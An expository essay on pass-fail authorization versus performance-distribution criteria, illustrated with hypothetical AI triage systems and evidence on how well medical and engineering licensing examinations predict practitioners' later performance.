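# Pass-fail approval of AI systems compared with approval based on the full distribution of their performance

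## What a pass mark records and what it leaves out

Authorization is a decision by a regulator, company or institution that a person or system may do a certain kind of work. A medical board authorizes doctors, an engineering board authorizes engineers, and a hospital authorizes the software that sorts its incoming patients. Many such decisions rest on a pass-fail gate, in which the authorizing body compares a test result with a fixed threshold and records only whether the candidate reached it. On an examination, this threshold is called the pass mark or cut score. The alternative is to base authorization on the competence distribution, which is how performance varies across kinds of case, inputs and repeated attempts. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions about the same candidate.

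Two hypothetical AI systems do triage, sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Each case is either urgent or not urgent. Cases that make similar demands are grouped into ten equally common types, such as chest pain or fever in infants. System A gets 95% of cases right on every type. System B gets 99% right on nine types and 59% on the tenth. B's average is (9 × 99% + 59%) / 10 = 95%, the same as A's, so both systems clear a pass mark of 90%.

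Among 1,000 patients, each system makes about 50 mistakes. A makes five on each type. B makes one on each of nine types and 41 on the tenth, where its advice is not much better than a coin toss. B's average therefore depends on the mix of patients. It falls below the pass mark when the tenth type makes up more than 22.5% of patients, and at a clinic where the share is 30%, B gets only 87% right. A stays at 95% whatever the mix. A reader could not work out these differences from the 95% average, and a record that both systems were approved gives even less information.

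### Decision, criterion and record

Arguments about such tests tend to confuse the decision, the criterion and the record. The decision is what the hospital does, and it is usually yes or no. The criterion is the rule the hospital uses to decide, which may rely on one average or several measures. The record is what patients, other hospitals and courts can look up afterwards, which may be just a pass or fail result or a profile of the system's performance.

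A yes-or-no decision can rest on a full distribution. The hospital could look at all ten scores and refuse any system with a score below 90%. That rule would admit A and refuse B. The record can also include more than the decision. If the hospital admitted B on its average but published the ten scores, a clinic with many patients of the tenth type would know not to use it. The complaint that approval is binary is therefore slightly mistaken, because somebody has to decide whether to switch the system on. The information is lost in the criterion applied before the decision or in the record kept after it.

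The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but names no figure. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, start with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. They treat four choices as separate value judgements: which measures to use, whether to combine them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Keeping the measures separate makes the record more informative but still requires judgement, because someone must set a threshold for each.

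A pass or fail result can mean different things in different places. In 2017, pass marks for the US bar examination ranged from 129 to 145 across jurisdictions on a common 200-point scale, according to The Bar Examiner, so a law graduate who scored 137 would have passed in some jurisdictions and failed in others.

### Four kinds of variation

Variation between practitioners is the difference in performance among people who hold the same licence. If A were a team of twenty nurses, its 95% could be the average of some nurses at 99% and others at 85%, and a patient's chances would depend on who was on shift. A single program does not vary in this way, but every hospital that installs B gets the same weakness on the tenth type.

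B differs from A in how much its performance varies between case types. People's performance varies this way too. In the clinical part of a Japanese board examination for family doctors, Onishi et al. (2018) attributed 5% to 12% of the variance in scores to some doctors being better than others overall, and 15% to 20% to particular doctors doing unusually well or badly at particular stations.

Results can also vary with the wording of a case. A nurse may type "crushing chest pain" or "tight feeling across the chest" about the same patient, and a system may answer only one correctly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by writing five paraphrases of every task and dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals. If A's 95% came from one wording per case, the test doesn't measure how A performs on other wordings.

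Finally, a system may give different answers to the same input on repeated runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes this from sensitivity to changed inputs, and the distinction matters to anyone repairing the fault. One version of A might always fail on the same 5% of cases, while another might fail on any given case in one run out of twenty. Both would score 95%. Rerunning the first version would not help, because the same patients would get the same wrong answers. With the second, the hospital could run each case three times and take the majority answer, which would raise accuracy from 95% to 99.3% if the runs are independent. The same method would do little for B's tenth type, raising accuracy only from 59% to 63% even if all B's errors there were random.

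Rabanser and colleagues measure this distinction with a consistency score. If p is a system's success rate over repeated runs of one task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. The first version of A always succeeds or always fails on a given case, so p is 1 or 0 and it scores 1, the maximum. The second has p = 0.95 on every case and scores 0.81. B would score 0.03 on its tenth type if its errors there were purely random. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times on each of 15 models, turning off deliberate randomness where possible, and found that models able to solve a task often failed it on another run.

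One run per case cannot settle which version of A a hospital has, because the total variance is the same for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise in test results into a part that comes from different answers to the same question and a part that comes from which questions the examiner happened to pick, and the two add up to the total. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is now the overall average, so at 95% it is 0.0475 for both versions of A and for B. All of this variance is between cases in the first version of A and within cases in the second, so the examiner has to repeat cases to tell them apart. Differences between case types, which account for 0.0144 of B's 0.0475, are easier to find because an examiner who labels the types can see them in single runs.

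The same thing happened in a real pair of tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model, developed for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that divides variance in this way. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares two tasks on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%: solving word problems about small tables of data and judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each individual question but differed more from question to question than on the logic task. A pass mark of 80% would have recorded both results as passes and left out this difference.

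### How examiners choose the number

The most common way to set a pass mark in professional licensing is the Angoff method and its modified forms, according to *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025). A panel of judges who know the profession first agrees on a description of a candidate who is just competent enough to pass. Each judge then goes through the examination question by question and estimates what fraction of such candidates would answer correctly. In the University of Edinburgh's version (2024), the judges meet to discuss any question on which their estimates differ by more than 0.2, look at how real candidates did if there are data, and estimate again on their own.

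The rest is arithmetic. A question that a judge thinks 60% of borderline candidates would get right adds 0.6 to that judge's total. Suppose three judges arrive at totals of 72, 75 and 78 on a 100-question paper. The pass mark is the mean, 75. The spread of the totals, here a standard deviation of 3, gives an idea of how far the judges disagree, and Ricker takes it as the standard error of the pass mark. (That is cautious. The error of an average over several independent judges would normally be smaller than the spread among them.)

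The panel estimates what a barely acceptable candidate should manage on each question. The examiners then add the estimates into one number and compare only the candidate's total with it, so they don't apply the standard for each question. If a panel judged triage systems this way and set the barely acceptable level at 90% on each of the ten types, B would pass despite scoring 31 points below the level in the panel's own worksheets for one type.

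The estimates are shaky. Margolis and colleagues report that judges find them hard to make. Judges who qualified long ago may expect too much because they forget how little a newcomer knows, while others may expect too little because they underestimate how thoroughly candidates prepare. Panels therefore often see what share of candidates would fail under their proposed mark and can revise it, and in many professions a governing board makes the final choice. Margolis and colleagues cite an older study which found that boards lowered the mark on licensing tests when practitioners were in short supply, although the profession's own testing standards rule out taking shortages into account.

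A pass mark can vary considerably with the method used to set it. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, Yim and Shin (2020) had 16 nursing professors judge two mock versions of Korea's national nursing examination, which has traditionally used a fixed mark of 60%. The professors arrived at 74.4 and 76.8. According to *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, there is no "gold standard" for a cut score, and the result depends on the method and the panel. A documented judgement by people who know the work is still better than a round figure chosen out of habit. It is therefore worth asking who set a 90% threshold for an AI system, what they judged, and how they defined performance that is barely good enough.

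### Whether strengths may offset weaknesses

Examiners who set a test with ten parts, like the ten case types here, must decide whether excellent work on nine can make up for poor work on the tenth. Compensatory scoring allows this because the examiners combine the parts and apply one pass mark to the result. Conjunctive scoring requires the candidate to pass each part. B passed on its average across the case types, which is a compensatory rule.

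Clinical examiners have long worried about this. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, medical students perform a simulated task at each of a series of stations. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, note that under a purely compensatory rule, where strong stations offset weak ones, a student could pass after failing most of the stations. Many schools therefore also require students to pass a minimum number of stations, such as 11 out of 16. Some require everyone to pass one particular station, informally called a "killer station". Homer and Russell find that hard to defend, since performance at one station is too unreliable to determine the whole result. They are also uneasy about minimum numbers fixed in advance, because these ignore how hard that year's stations are.

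To compare the rules, suppose a hospital tests triage systems A and B on 100 cases, ten of each type, and each answer is right with the stated probability, independently of the others. Their chances of passing are as follows.

| Rule | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90 of the 100 cases right | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| At least 9 of 10 right on every type | 40.6% | 3.9% |
| At least 9 of 10 right on nine or more types | 78.9% | 96.4% |

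The compensatory rule in the first row does not distinguish between the systems. If anything, it favours B, whose total varies slightly less from test to test. The conjunctive rule in the second row rejects B almost every time. It also rejects A in about six tests out of ten, although A's true accuracy is 95% on every type, because each type is tested on only ten cases and an unlucky sample on any of the ten types is enough to fail A. The examiners' compromise in the third row favours B over A, because requiring a minimum number of passed parts protects against a candidate who is weak in many parts, and B is weak in only one.

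The same drawback appears in real examinations. Onishi et al. took the scores of 251 candidates for the Japanese certificate, which has four parts, and simulated both rules (the association that runs the examination does not publish its cut scores). With full compensation, 4.8% would have failed, compared with 18.7% with a separate hurdle for each part. They also report a reliability of 0.86 for the compensatory version and 0.33 for the conjunctive one, but these figures are not directly comparable, because the first describes the combined score and the second describes the consistency of pass-fail decisions. A comparison within the conjunctive rule is fairer. Merging the two clinical parts, which left three hurdles, raised the consistency of decisions from 0.33 to 0.50.

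A hospital can still judge every case type separately, but it needs enough cases of each type, and so does a published profile. Margolis and colleagues warn that scores for parts of an examination typically rest on few questions and add little to the total score, because the test was designed to measure the total. If such a test is used to report ten separate scores, some of the differences between them are likely to be noise.

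### Error at the pass mark

A single total is itself noisy, and the noise does the most harm near the threshold. *Standard setting* follows the measurement theorist Michael Kane in distinguishing the standard from the pass mark. The standard is a boundary in true performance, which nobody observes directly, while the pass mark is a point on the scale of observed scores. A candidate can therefore be below the standard but score above the pass mark, or the reverse.

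Suppose a candidate, human or machine, would get 88% of all possible questions right. The pass mark is 90, so this candidate should fail. The examiners draw 100 questions at random, and the number of correct answers X then follows a binomial distribution. The chance of passing is

P(X ≥ 90) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.88^k × 0.12^(100 − k), with k running from 90 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the candidate gets right. The sum is 0.334. One time in three, a candidate who is not good enough passes. The opposite error is also common: a candidate whose true level is 92% fails with a probability of about 18%.

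Examiners can reduce false passes by accepting more false fails. One remedy Homer and Russell mention is to add a standard error of measurement to the pass mark. For a candidate at the boundary, the standard error is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 questions, which moves the mark to 93. The 88% candidate now passes only 8% of the time, and the 92% candidate fails 55% of the time. Which error is worse depends on the work. Margolis and colleagues observe that society suffers from a false pass and the candidate from a false fail, and that a testing body can never tell which of the people near the line it has misjudged.

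Retakes make false passes more likely. If the 88% candidate can take three independent versions of the exam and needs to pass only one, the chance of passing rises from 33% to 70%. A developer who can submit a system repeatedly, or test it privately until it happens to score well, has the same advantage.

The calculation assumes that the 100 questions are a fair sample of a larger set. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions, which is more uncertain. A score of 90 may be correct for the questions on the test but wrong as an estimate for the larger set. Even an accurate estimate would not be enough for a licence, because treating patients differs from answering questions. *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores* (Boulet, 2019) argues that evidence is more properly needed for the pass-fail decision than for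 the score, and that some of the most persuasive evidence would be a link between scores and results in practice. For doctors, this evidence is also the hardest to get, since those who fail never practise.

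## What medical licensing examinations predict

Hospitals record who treated each patient and whether the patient survived, so researchers can compare doctors' examination scores with their patients' later outcomes. These studies examine both how well a test score predicts later performance in real work, called its predictive validity, and how much doctors who all passed still differ from one another. Roughly, they find that examination scores predict care to some extent but leave most of the differences between doctors unexplained.

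Doctors must pass the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to get a licence in the United States. Many then take an examination in their specialty to become "board certified", which the law does not require. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) runs the examination for specialists in adult medicine. Canada's licensing examination is the Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examination, which for many years had a written Part I and a Part II with simulated patients.

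### Scores and deaths in hospital

Norcini et al. (2014) studied doctors who had trained abroad and were treating heart attack and heart failure patients in Pennsylvania. As *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* recounts, the patients of doctors with poorer USMLE results had higher mortality a decade after the examination. A difference of one standard deviation in score went with a difference of about 4% in the risk of death. (About two thirds of doctors score within one standard deviation of the average.)

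A larger study used data from the same state and also included doctors trained in the US. *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care* (Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues, 2023) examined 196,881 hospitalizations of patients with heart failure, a heart attack, a stroke, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, under the care of 1,765 family physicians and general internists. After adjustment for characteristics of patients, doctors and hospitals, each additional standard deviation in a doctor's score was associated with about 6% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 0.99). The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Patients of higher-scoring doctors also went home slightly sooner, but the difference was too small to matter in practice.

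Patients in one hospital share its nurses, equipment and intensive care unit, so their outcomes are not independent. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, therefore reanalysed the Pennsylvania records with a multilevel model, which separates differences between hospitals from differences between the doctors in them. They kept one hospitalization per patient, leaving 150,907 patients, of whom 4,021 (2.7%) died, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. The odds ratio was again 0.94, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.99.

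Neither analysis fully accounts for the possibility that high scorers get jobs at better hospitals. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) addressed this more directly in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* by comparing doctors within the same hospital. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialize in caring for inpatients, through 455,120 hospitalizations of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of ABIM certification scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (interval 3.1% to 13.0%). Since 3.5% of all patients died in that time, this is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations. The doctors in the bottom quarter had still passed the exam, according to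 Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival*.

Gray and colleagues also studied "milestone" ratings, in which training programmes regularly judge a young doctor's competence. High ratings were not associated with fewer deaths, and the estimate was a 2.7% increase, with an interval from a 5.2% decrease to a 10.6% increase. That range overlaps with the one for examination scores, so the ratings may have some predictive value that the study could not detect. Gray draws a stronger conclusion in ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), taking the result as support for standardized examinations over measures that depend on evaluators' subjective judgement.

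The Pennsylvania and Medicare results are on different scales, though they look similar. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter. Over that distance, the Pennsylvania odds ratio would imply a reduction of about 14%, compared with the 8% that Gray and colleagues found. This comparison is loose because the examinations and the patients differ. Still, one would expect a smaller Medicare effect if the Pennsylvania figure partly reflected where high scorers work. The Medicare effect also shrank to 3.5% for deaths within 30 days, perhaps because later deaths depend less on the doctor who was in charge in hospital.

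A further study used ABIM's newer assessment, in which certified doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions every three months. According to ABIM (2025), patients of hospitalists who scored in the top quarter again had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations. The researchers had data on more than 4,000 doctors and 260,000 hospitalizations. However, they compared scores with the care doctors had given in the two years before taking part, so the result shows that scores and care are correlated but not that scores predict later care.

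### How far apart licensed doctors remain

Before adding any scores to the model, Abulela and colleagues also estimated that about 5% of the variation in mortality lay between physicians and 12% between hospitals. In log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of death, the variance was 0.19 between physicians and 0.48 between hospitals. Models of this kind conventionally use π²/3, or 3.29, as the variance between individual patients. The physicians' share is therefore 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48 + 3.29), or 4.8%.

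The share is only five per cent because most of the total comes from differences between patients that no doctor controls. A rough calculation, which Abulela and colleagues do not make, gives a better idea of how much physicians differ. In their final model the variance between physicians is 0.20, so the standard deviation is √0.20 = 0.45. A physician one standard deviation worse than average differs from one who is a standard deviation better by 0.89 log-odds, which means that the worse physician's patients have about e^0.89 = 2.4 times the odds of dying. The table applies the same calculation to hospitals and to examination scores, taking the overall death rate of 2.7% as the middle.

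| What differs | Deaths per 1,000, one standard deviation better | Deaths per 1,000, one standard deviation worse | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 14 | 52 | 4.0 |
| Physician | 17 | 41 | 2.4 |
| Physician's USMLE score | 25 | 28 | 1.13 |

The score therefore accounts for very little of the difference between physicians. Its coefficient is about −0.06 per standard deviation, so it contributes a variance of 0.06², or about 0.004, roughly 2% of 0.20. Even with an odds ratio of 0.89, the favourable end of the confidence interval, the share would be under 7%. Consistent with this, the variance between physicians in the fitted models was 0.19 both before and after Abulela and colleagues added the score.

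The figure of 2.4 probably overstates differences in skill. Abulela and colleagues measured each patient's age and illnesses relative to the average of the patient's group. This adjusts for differences among patients within a group, but a doctor whose patients are all unusually old or sick can still look worse than a colleague with healthier ones. Some of the variance between physicians, and between hospitals, therefore probably comes from differences between their patients. The 2% is uncertain too, because removing those differences would shrink the total the score is compared with and might change the score's coefficient.

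These data also can't reliably identify individual bad doctors. On average each physician had 87 patients, of whom 2.3 died, and a doctor with five deaths could easily have been unlucky. A model can estimate how much doctors vary as a group even if it can't rank them, because luck averages out much better over 1,744 doctors than over one. To publish a mortality figure for each doctor, an authority would need far more patients per doctor.

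### Complaints and sanctions

Deaths are rare and have many causes, so other researchers have looked at complaints. Tamblyn et al. (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. Wenghofer and Boulet (2022), in *Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examinations and performance in future practice*, report that doctors in the lowest quarter on either part of the examination tended to have more complaints that regulators thought worth investigating. The score for communicating with patients predicted these complaints best, and a score two standard deviations lower was associated with about 38% more of them. The communication score was also the best predictor of complaints about communication, which scores for problem solving and gathering information did not predict.

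This pattern is stronger evidence than a simple correlation between scores and complaints. If high scores only reflected a privileged background or a good first job, we would have little reason to expect the communication score to predict communication complaints in particular. Scores for separate parts of an examination are often too noisy to be useful, but here the communication score provided information that the total score would have obscured.

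In 2020, Alberta's medical regulator and the Medical Council of Canada examined how the pass-fail result itself related to complaints against doctors. Scores from older versions of the examination were not comparable, so the study used only whether each of 3,404 doctors had passed at the first attempt. Doctors who had failed Part I at first averaged 1.34 complaints each, compared with 0.62 for those who had passed. Adjusting for years in practice, specialty, country of training and other characteristics removed much of this gap, but those who had failed still had 27% more complaints. Everyone in the study had a licence by then, and the licence did not show which doctors had failed at first and so had a higher risk of complaint.

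*Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians' Future Performance* (2024) also studied doctors in Alberta, using full scores but a much smaller sample. Of 1,201 family doctors, only 539 had complete records, and 38 of those had at least one "non-dismissed" complaint. Besides upheld complaints, this category includes cases in which the regulator gave the doctor advice or only acknowledged receiving the complaint. Each additional point on Part I was associated with 0.6% lower odds of having such a complaint.

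The paper converts this to a 60% increase in the odds for a score 100 points (one standard deviation) lower. That figure was calculated by multiplying 0.6% by 100, but odds ratios compound, so the correct increase is 83% (1 / 0.994^100 = 1.83). Because 0.994 is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 74% to 92% before allowing for sampling error. That error must be considerable, since the model had eight predictors and only 38 cases. The researchers also used a significance threshold of p < 0.1, which is looser than the usual 0.05. The direction of the effect agrees with the earlier studies, but its size is very uncertain.

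Complaints and deaths measure different things, as the results for doctors trained abroad show. These doctors had more complaints in both Alberta studies. In Pennsylvania, however, Abulela and colleagues found that their patients had 17% lower odds of dying than the patients of US graduates. A doctor's manner or accent may influence whether patients complain, and patients may never learn of a bad clinical decision. An authority's view of foreign graduates would therefore depend on which outcome it used to judge doctors.

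### The doctors missing from the data

All of these studies lack data on the people who failed, which weakens the measured correlation. This problem is called range restriction, and because of it Abulela and colleagues expect their result to understate the true association.

Suppose that scores and later quality of care both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 among all candidates. If the lowest-scoring fifth fail and never practise, the correlation among the rest is 0.40, and if the lowest-scoring half fail, it is 0.33. Range restriction can therefore hide a good part of a strong relationship, but at ordinary failure rates it does not make it negligible. The odds ratio also changes only slightly. Removing the lowest fifth reduces the standard deviation of scores to 76% of its original value, so an odds ratio of 0.94 per standard deviation among licensed doctors corresponds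 to about 0.92 among all candidates.

This correction assumes that the relationship is the same below the pass mark as above it, but the value of a licensing examination may depend on whether that is true. Perhaps a doctor who scores slightly above the mark is nearly as good as one with a top score, while someone far below it would be dangerous. The examination would then protect patients well, even though scores among licensed doctors would predict almost nothing. Wenghofer and Boulet accept that the studies cannot show whether people who pass are "safe to practise", partly because none has used an outcome that separates safe doctors from unsafe ones. They also rule out licensing people who failed, which a randomized trial would require.

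Board certification allows a partial comparison of doctors on either side of a pass mark, because doctors without it can still treat patients. Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, reviewed such comparisons and found mixed results. Among 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks, Chen et al. (2006) found that certified doctors gave the recommended drugs more often, but their patients' mortality was no lower. Norcini et al. (2002) found 15% lower mortality with certified doctors across 40,684 heart attack admissions. In the Pennsylvania data, Abulela and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of certification after adjusting for scores and other characteristics, although the estimate favoured certified doctors. These comparisons also don't cleanly separate doctors who passed from those who failed, since some uncertified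 doctors never took the examination.

Wenghofer and Boulet note that studies comparing patient outcomes in countries with and without licensing examinations have found few differences. This is some evidence against the idea that examinations keep out many dangerous doctors, but countries also differ in how they select and train medical students. A country without a licensing examination may remove weak students earlier.

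A hospital that tests software can avoid this gap. It can take a triage system that failed its test, run it on old cases or alongside the nurses without showing them its advice, and compare its errors with those of systems that passed. This puts no patient at risk, and the hospital learns whether its pass mark of 90% separates systems that differ in practice.

### The examiners' interest and the critics' case

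Examining bodies produced much of this evidence. Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps run the USMLE, carried out the 2025 reanalysis and declared no conflicts of interest. ABIM employs Gray and some of his co-authors. The Medical Council of Canada helped produce both Alberta studies, and Wenghofer and Boulet wrote their review for a task force advising the council on its future assessments.

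*Journal Club*, on the blog The Sheriff of Sodium, criticises the 2023 Pennsylvania study in detail. Examinees' fees paid for the study, and its authors made many choices in analysing the data, any of which could favour the result their employer would like. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because no one else has every doctor's scores. The reanalysis by Abulela and colleagues answers part of this objection, since it used a different statistical model and found nearly the same odds ratio. However, it used the same records, and two of its four authors had also worked on the original study.

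The critique also points out that the 2023 study excluded doctors who called themselves hospitalists, although it was about hospital care. Gray and colleagues studied only hospitalists and found an association too, so the exclusion is unlikely to have created the one in the 2023 study.

A harder problem is that the study assigns each death to a single attending physician, although patients also depend on nurses, radiologists, consultants and night staff. If these colleagues' contributions were unrelated to the attending physician's score, they would mostly add noise and make the association look weaker than it is. If high scorers tend to have better colleagues, part of the benefit comes from those colleagues. Comparing doctors within one hospital reduces this bias but does not remove it, because departments and teams differ too.

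The Sheriff of Sodium also suspects a "Matthew effect", in which an early advantage brings further advantages. Training programmes use USMLE scores to choose among applicants, so a slightly better score may lead to a better programme and a better first job. The better training could then improve the doctor's care, even if the knowledge tested made no difference. None of these studies rules this out. Doctors take the ABIM examination after training, so it cannot have influenced which programme they entered, but those who do well on it probably did well on the earlier examinations too.

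Whether the link between scores and care is causal matters less to an authority that only wants to predict care than to one that hopes to improve it. A score can be a useful warning sign even if it has no effect on care. But a board that raised its pass mark to save lives would be relying on a causal link, as would a medical school that rebuilt its teaching around the test.

The critic and the examiners disagree more about how to describe the size of the effect than about the number. The Sheriff of Sodium puts the difference in mortality across the middle two thirds of doctors at 0.2 percentage points. The 2023 paper compares the effect with that of low-dose aspirin in people who already have heart disease or have had a stroke. Both descriptions can be fair, because a difference of two deaths per 1,000 patients adds up across a country's hospitals but is a poor reason for a patient to choose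 one doctor over another.

The best defence of the examinations is that the results are consistent. ABIM's *In this edition of News and Notes…* (2026) describes a review of 44 studies covering more than a million physicians. Better examination results were associated with lower mortality, fewer complaints, better prescribing and lower malpractice payments. ABIM calls the review independent, but researchers from the Medical Council of Canada took part in it. Studies of ABIM's requirement that doctors renew their certification are less favourable. According to *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, 16 of 33 found better outcomes, 14 found no association and three found worse outcomes. The two sets of findings are compatible because taking part in a renewal programme is different from scoring well on a test.

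An article in the Canadian Medical Association Journal goes further, arguing that there is no evidence that current licensing examinations are effective in ensuring patient safety, according to CLEAR's summary, *Canada: article supports graduated medical licensure*. This is close to what Wenghofer and Boulet concede if it refers to evidence about what happens at the pass mark. It is hard to defend as a claim that scores are unrelated to care, because studies in two countries, with different examinations and outcomes, nearly all link higher scores to better care. The most reasonable reading is that the link is slight and the reasons for it are partly unknown.

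### What a written examination misses

Doctors can know what to do and still not do it. Buscemi and colleagues describe a study of diabetes care in which a model that included doctors' examination scores explained only 13% of the variation in quality. In another study, even doctors with very high scores met all three standards for diabetes care only 40% of the time. Outside pressure could change behaviour much more. After the body that accredits US hospitals introduced standard performance measures in 2002, the share of heart attack patients who received aspirin on admission rose from 78% to 93% in two years, though doctors presumably already knew about aspirin.

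Supervisors may notice things that a written exam cannot test. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) linked the ratings of 1,349 new doctors to 87,885 surveys of their patients. Doctors whom supervisors had rated higher for communication received the best overall rating from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for the others. Gray and colleagues found that the same kind of ratings did not predict deaths. The ratings may still be informative about how doctors treat people, so whether they are valid depends on what the authority wants to know.

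Even within clinical reasoning, doing well on one case only weakly predicts doing well on the next. Researchers call this case specificity. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka described it in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), after watching doctors work through simulated patients. Later studies have typically found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between performance on different cases. The uneven results across stations in the Japanese examination for family doctors are an example of case specificity.

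Examiners deal with case specificity by using many cases. If the correlation between any two cases is r, the reliability of an average over n cases is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.2, the reliability is 0.2 for a single case, 0.8 for 16 cases and 0.9 for 36. Adding cases makes the average more reliable without making the doctor's performance more even, so high reliability doesn't show that a candidate is equally good at everything the licence covers. Likewise, a longer test would give the hospital a more precise estimate of triage system B's 95% without making B any better on its tenth type of case.

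Written examinations test manual skill even less directly. In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer et al. asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to submit a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. All 20 surgeons were already performing the operation on patients, yet their average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8 on a five-point scale. Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter. Patients died after 0.26% and 0.05% of operations, respectively.

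Complication rates differed nearly threefold between the top and bottom quarters of surgeons, while deaths differed by 8% between the top and bottom quarters of ABIM scores. The studies measured different outcomes, and each quarter of the surgical study contained only five surgeons, who chose their own videos. The better-rated surgeons also did the operation more often, so practice may explain both their technique and their results. Still, watching someone do the work plausibly reveals more about that work than a general examination taken years earlier. Hospitals decide separately which procedures a licensed doctor may perform.

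A small part of a licensed profession can account for a large share of its malpractice claims. Studdert et al. (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, analysed 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 US physicians over ten years. About 1% of all physicians, those with at least two paid claims, accounted for 32% of the claims.

These figures imply a profession of roughly 870,000 physicians. If all of them had had the same risk, chance alone would have given about 7% of the claims to physicians with two or more. The real share is more than four times as high. Differences between specialties explain part of the excess, since neurosurgeons attract many more claims than psychiatrists do, and a paid claim does not prove bad care. Even so, physicians who already had three paid claims were about three times as likely to have another as those who had one. All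 of these physicians had met the requirements for a licence, but their records in practice showed which of them were more likely to have further claims.

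## How engineering examines people and how it accepts designs

In the United States, engineers qualify for a licence partly by passing two examinations, and their clients learn only that they passed. The concrete in a building those engineers design is subject to a rule about its weakest batches. Engineering therefore combines pass-fail examinations for people with criteria for materials and machines based on the tail, the worst part of a distribution.

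### The two examinations

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, runs the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) and the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) examinations. Students usually take the FE examination around graduation. It covers mathematics, science and basic engineering. Engineers usually take the PE examination after about four years of work. It tests technical knowledge in one discipline. *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* (Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, 2011) explains that the examiners choose the content by surveying engineers about what their work requires. The PE examination leaves out ethics and professional practice, though many states test these separately.

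Figures in NCEES's *Squared* (2026) imply that 64% of first-time candidates and 33% of repeat candidates passed the FE examination in the year to September 2025. For the PE examination, the rates were 65% and 44%. Some states require a separate examination for structural engineers, which has much lower pass rates. Only 13% of first-time candidates passed its in-depth section on vertical loads in buildings.

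NCEES tells successful candidates that they passed but does not give them a score. Candidates who fail get a breakdown by topic, and universities can get reports on how their students did in each subject of the FE examination. A profile of strengths and weaknesses therefore exists, but a client choosing between two licensed engineers cannot see it.

In *Reliability and Validity of FE Exam Scores for Assessment of Individual Competence*, published by the American Society of Civil Engineers, Lawson (2007) concluded that FE scores are probably reliable and valid indicators of one person's minimal technical competence. They are less suitable for judging a degree programme, and Lawson rejects using overall pass rates to judge whole engineering colleges. One reason to agree is that pass rates differ by discipline. Among first-time candidates with accredited engineering degrees, 72% passed in mechanical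 engineering and 64% in civil engineering. A college with many mechanical engineers would look better than one with many civil engineers even if both taught equally well, just as triage system B's average depends on its mix of patients.

### Licences, wages and safety

Even if the FE examination measures competence well, that does not show that licensed engineers have fewer failures. Economists have mostly studied how licensing affects earnings, which should rise if it keeps many people out of a profession. Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018), in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, scored the strictness of each state's rules and compared engineers' earnings from 2001 to 2012. Engineers in the strictest states earned about 2% more. After adjustment for education, experience and other characteristics, the difference was 0.7%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points,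 so the true difference could easily be zero.

The results for the examination requirement itself were mixed. In one analysis, requiring a professional examination was associated with wages about 10% lower, although restricting the supply of engineers should raise wages. Only Ohio and Arkansas changed their requirement during the period, so this estimate is weak evidence.

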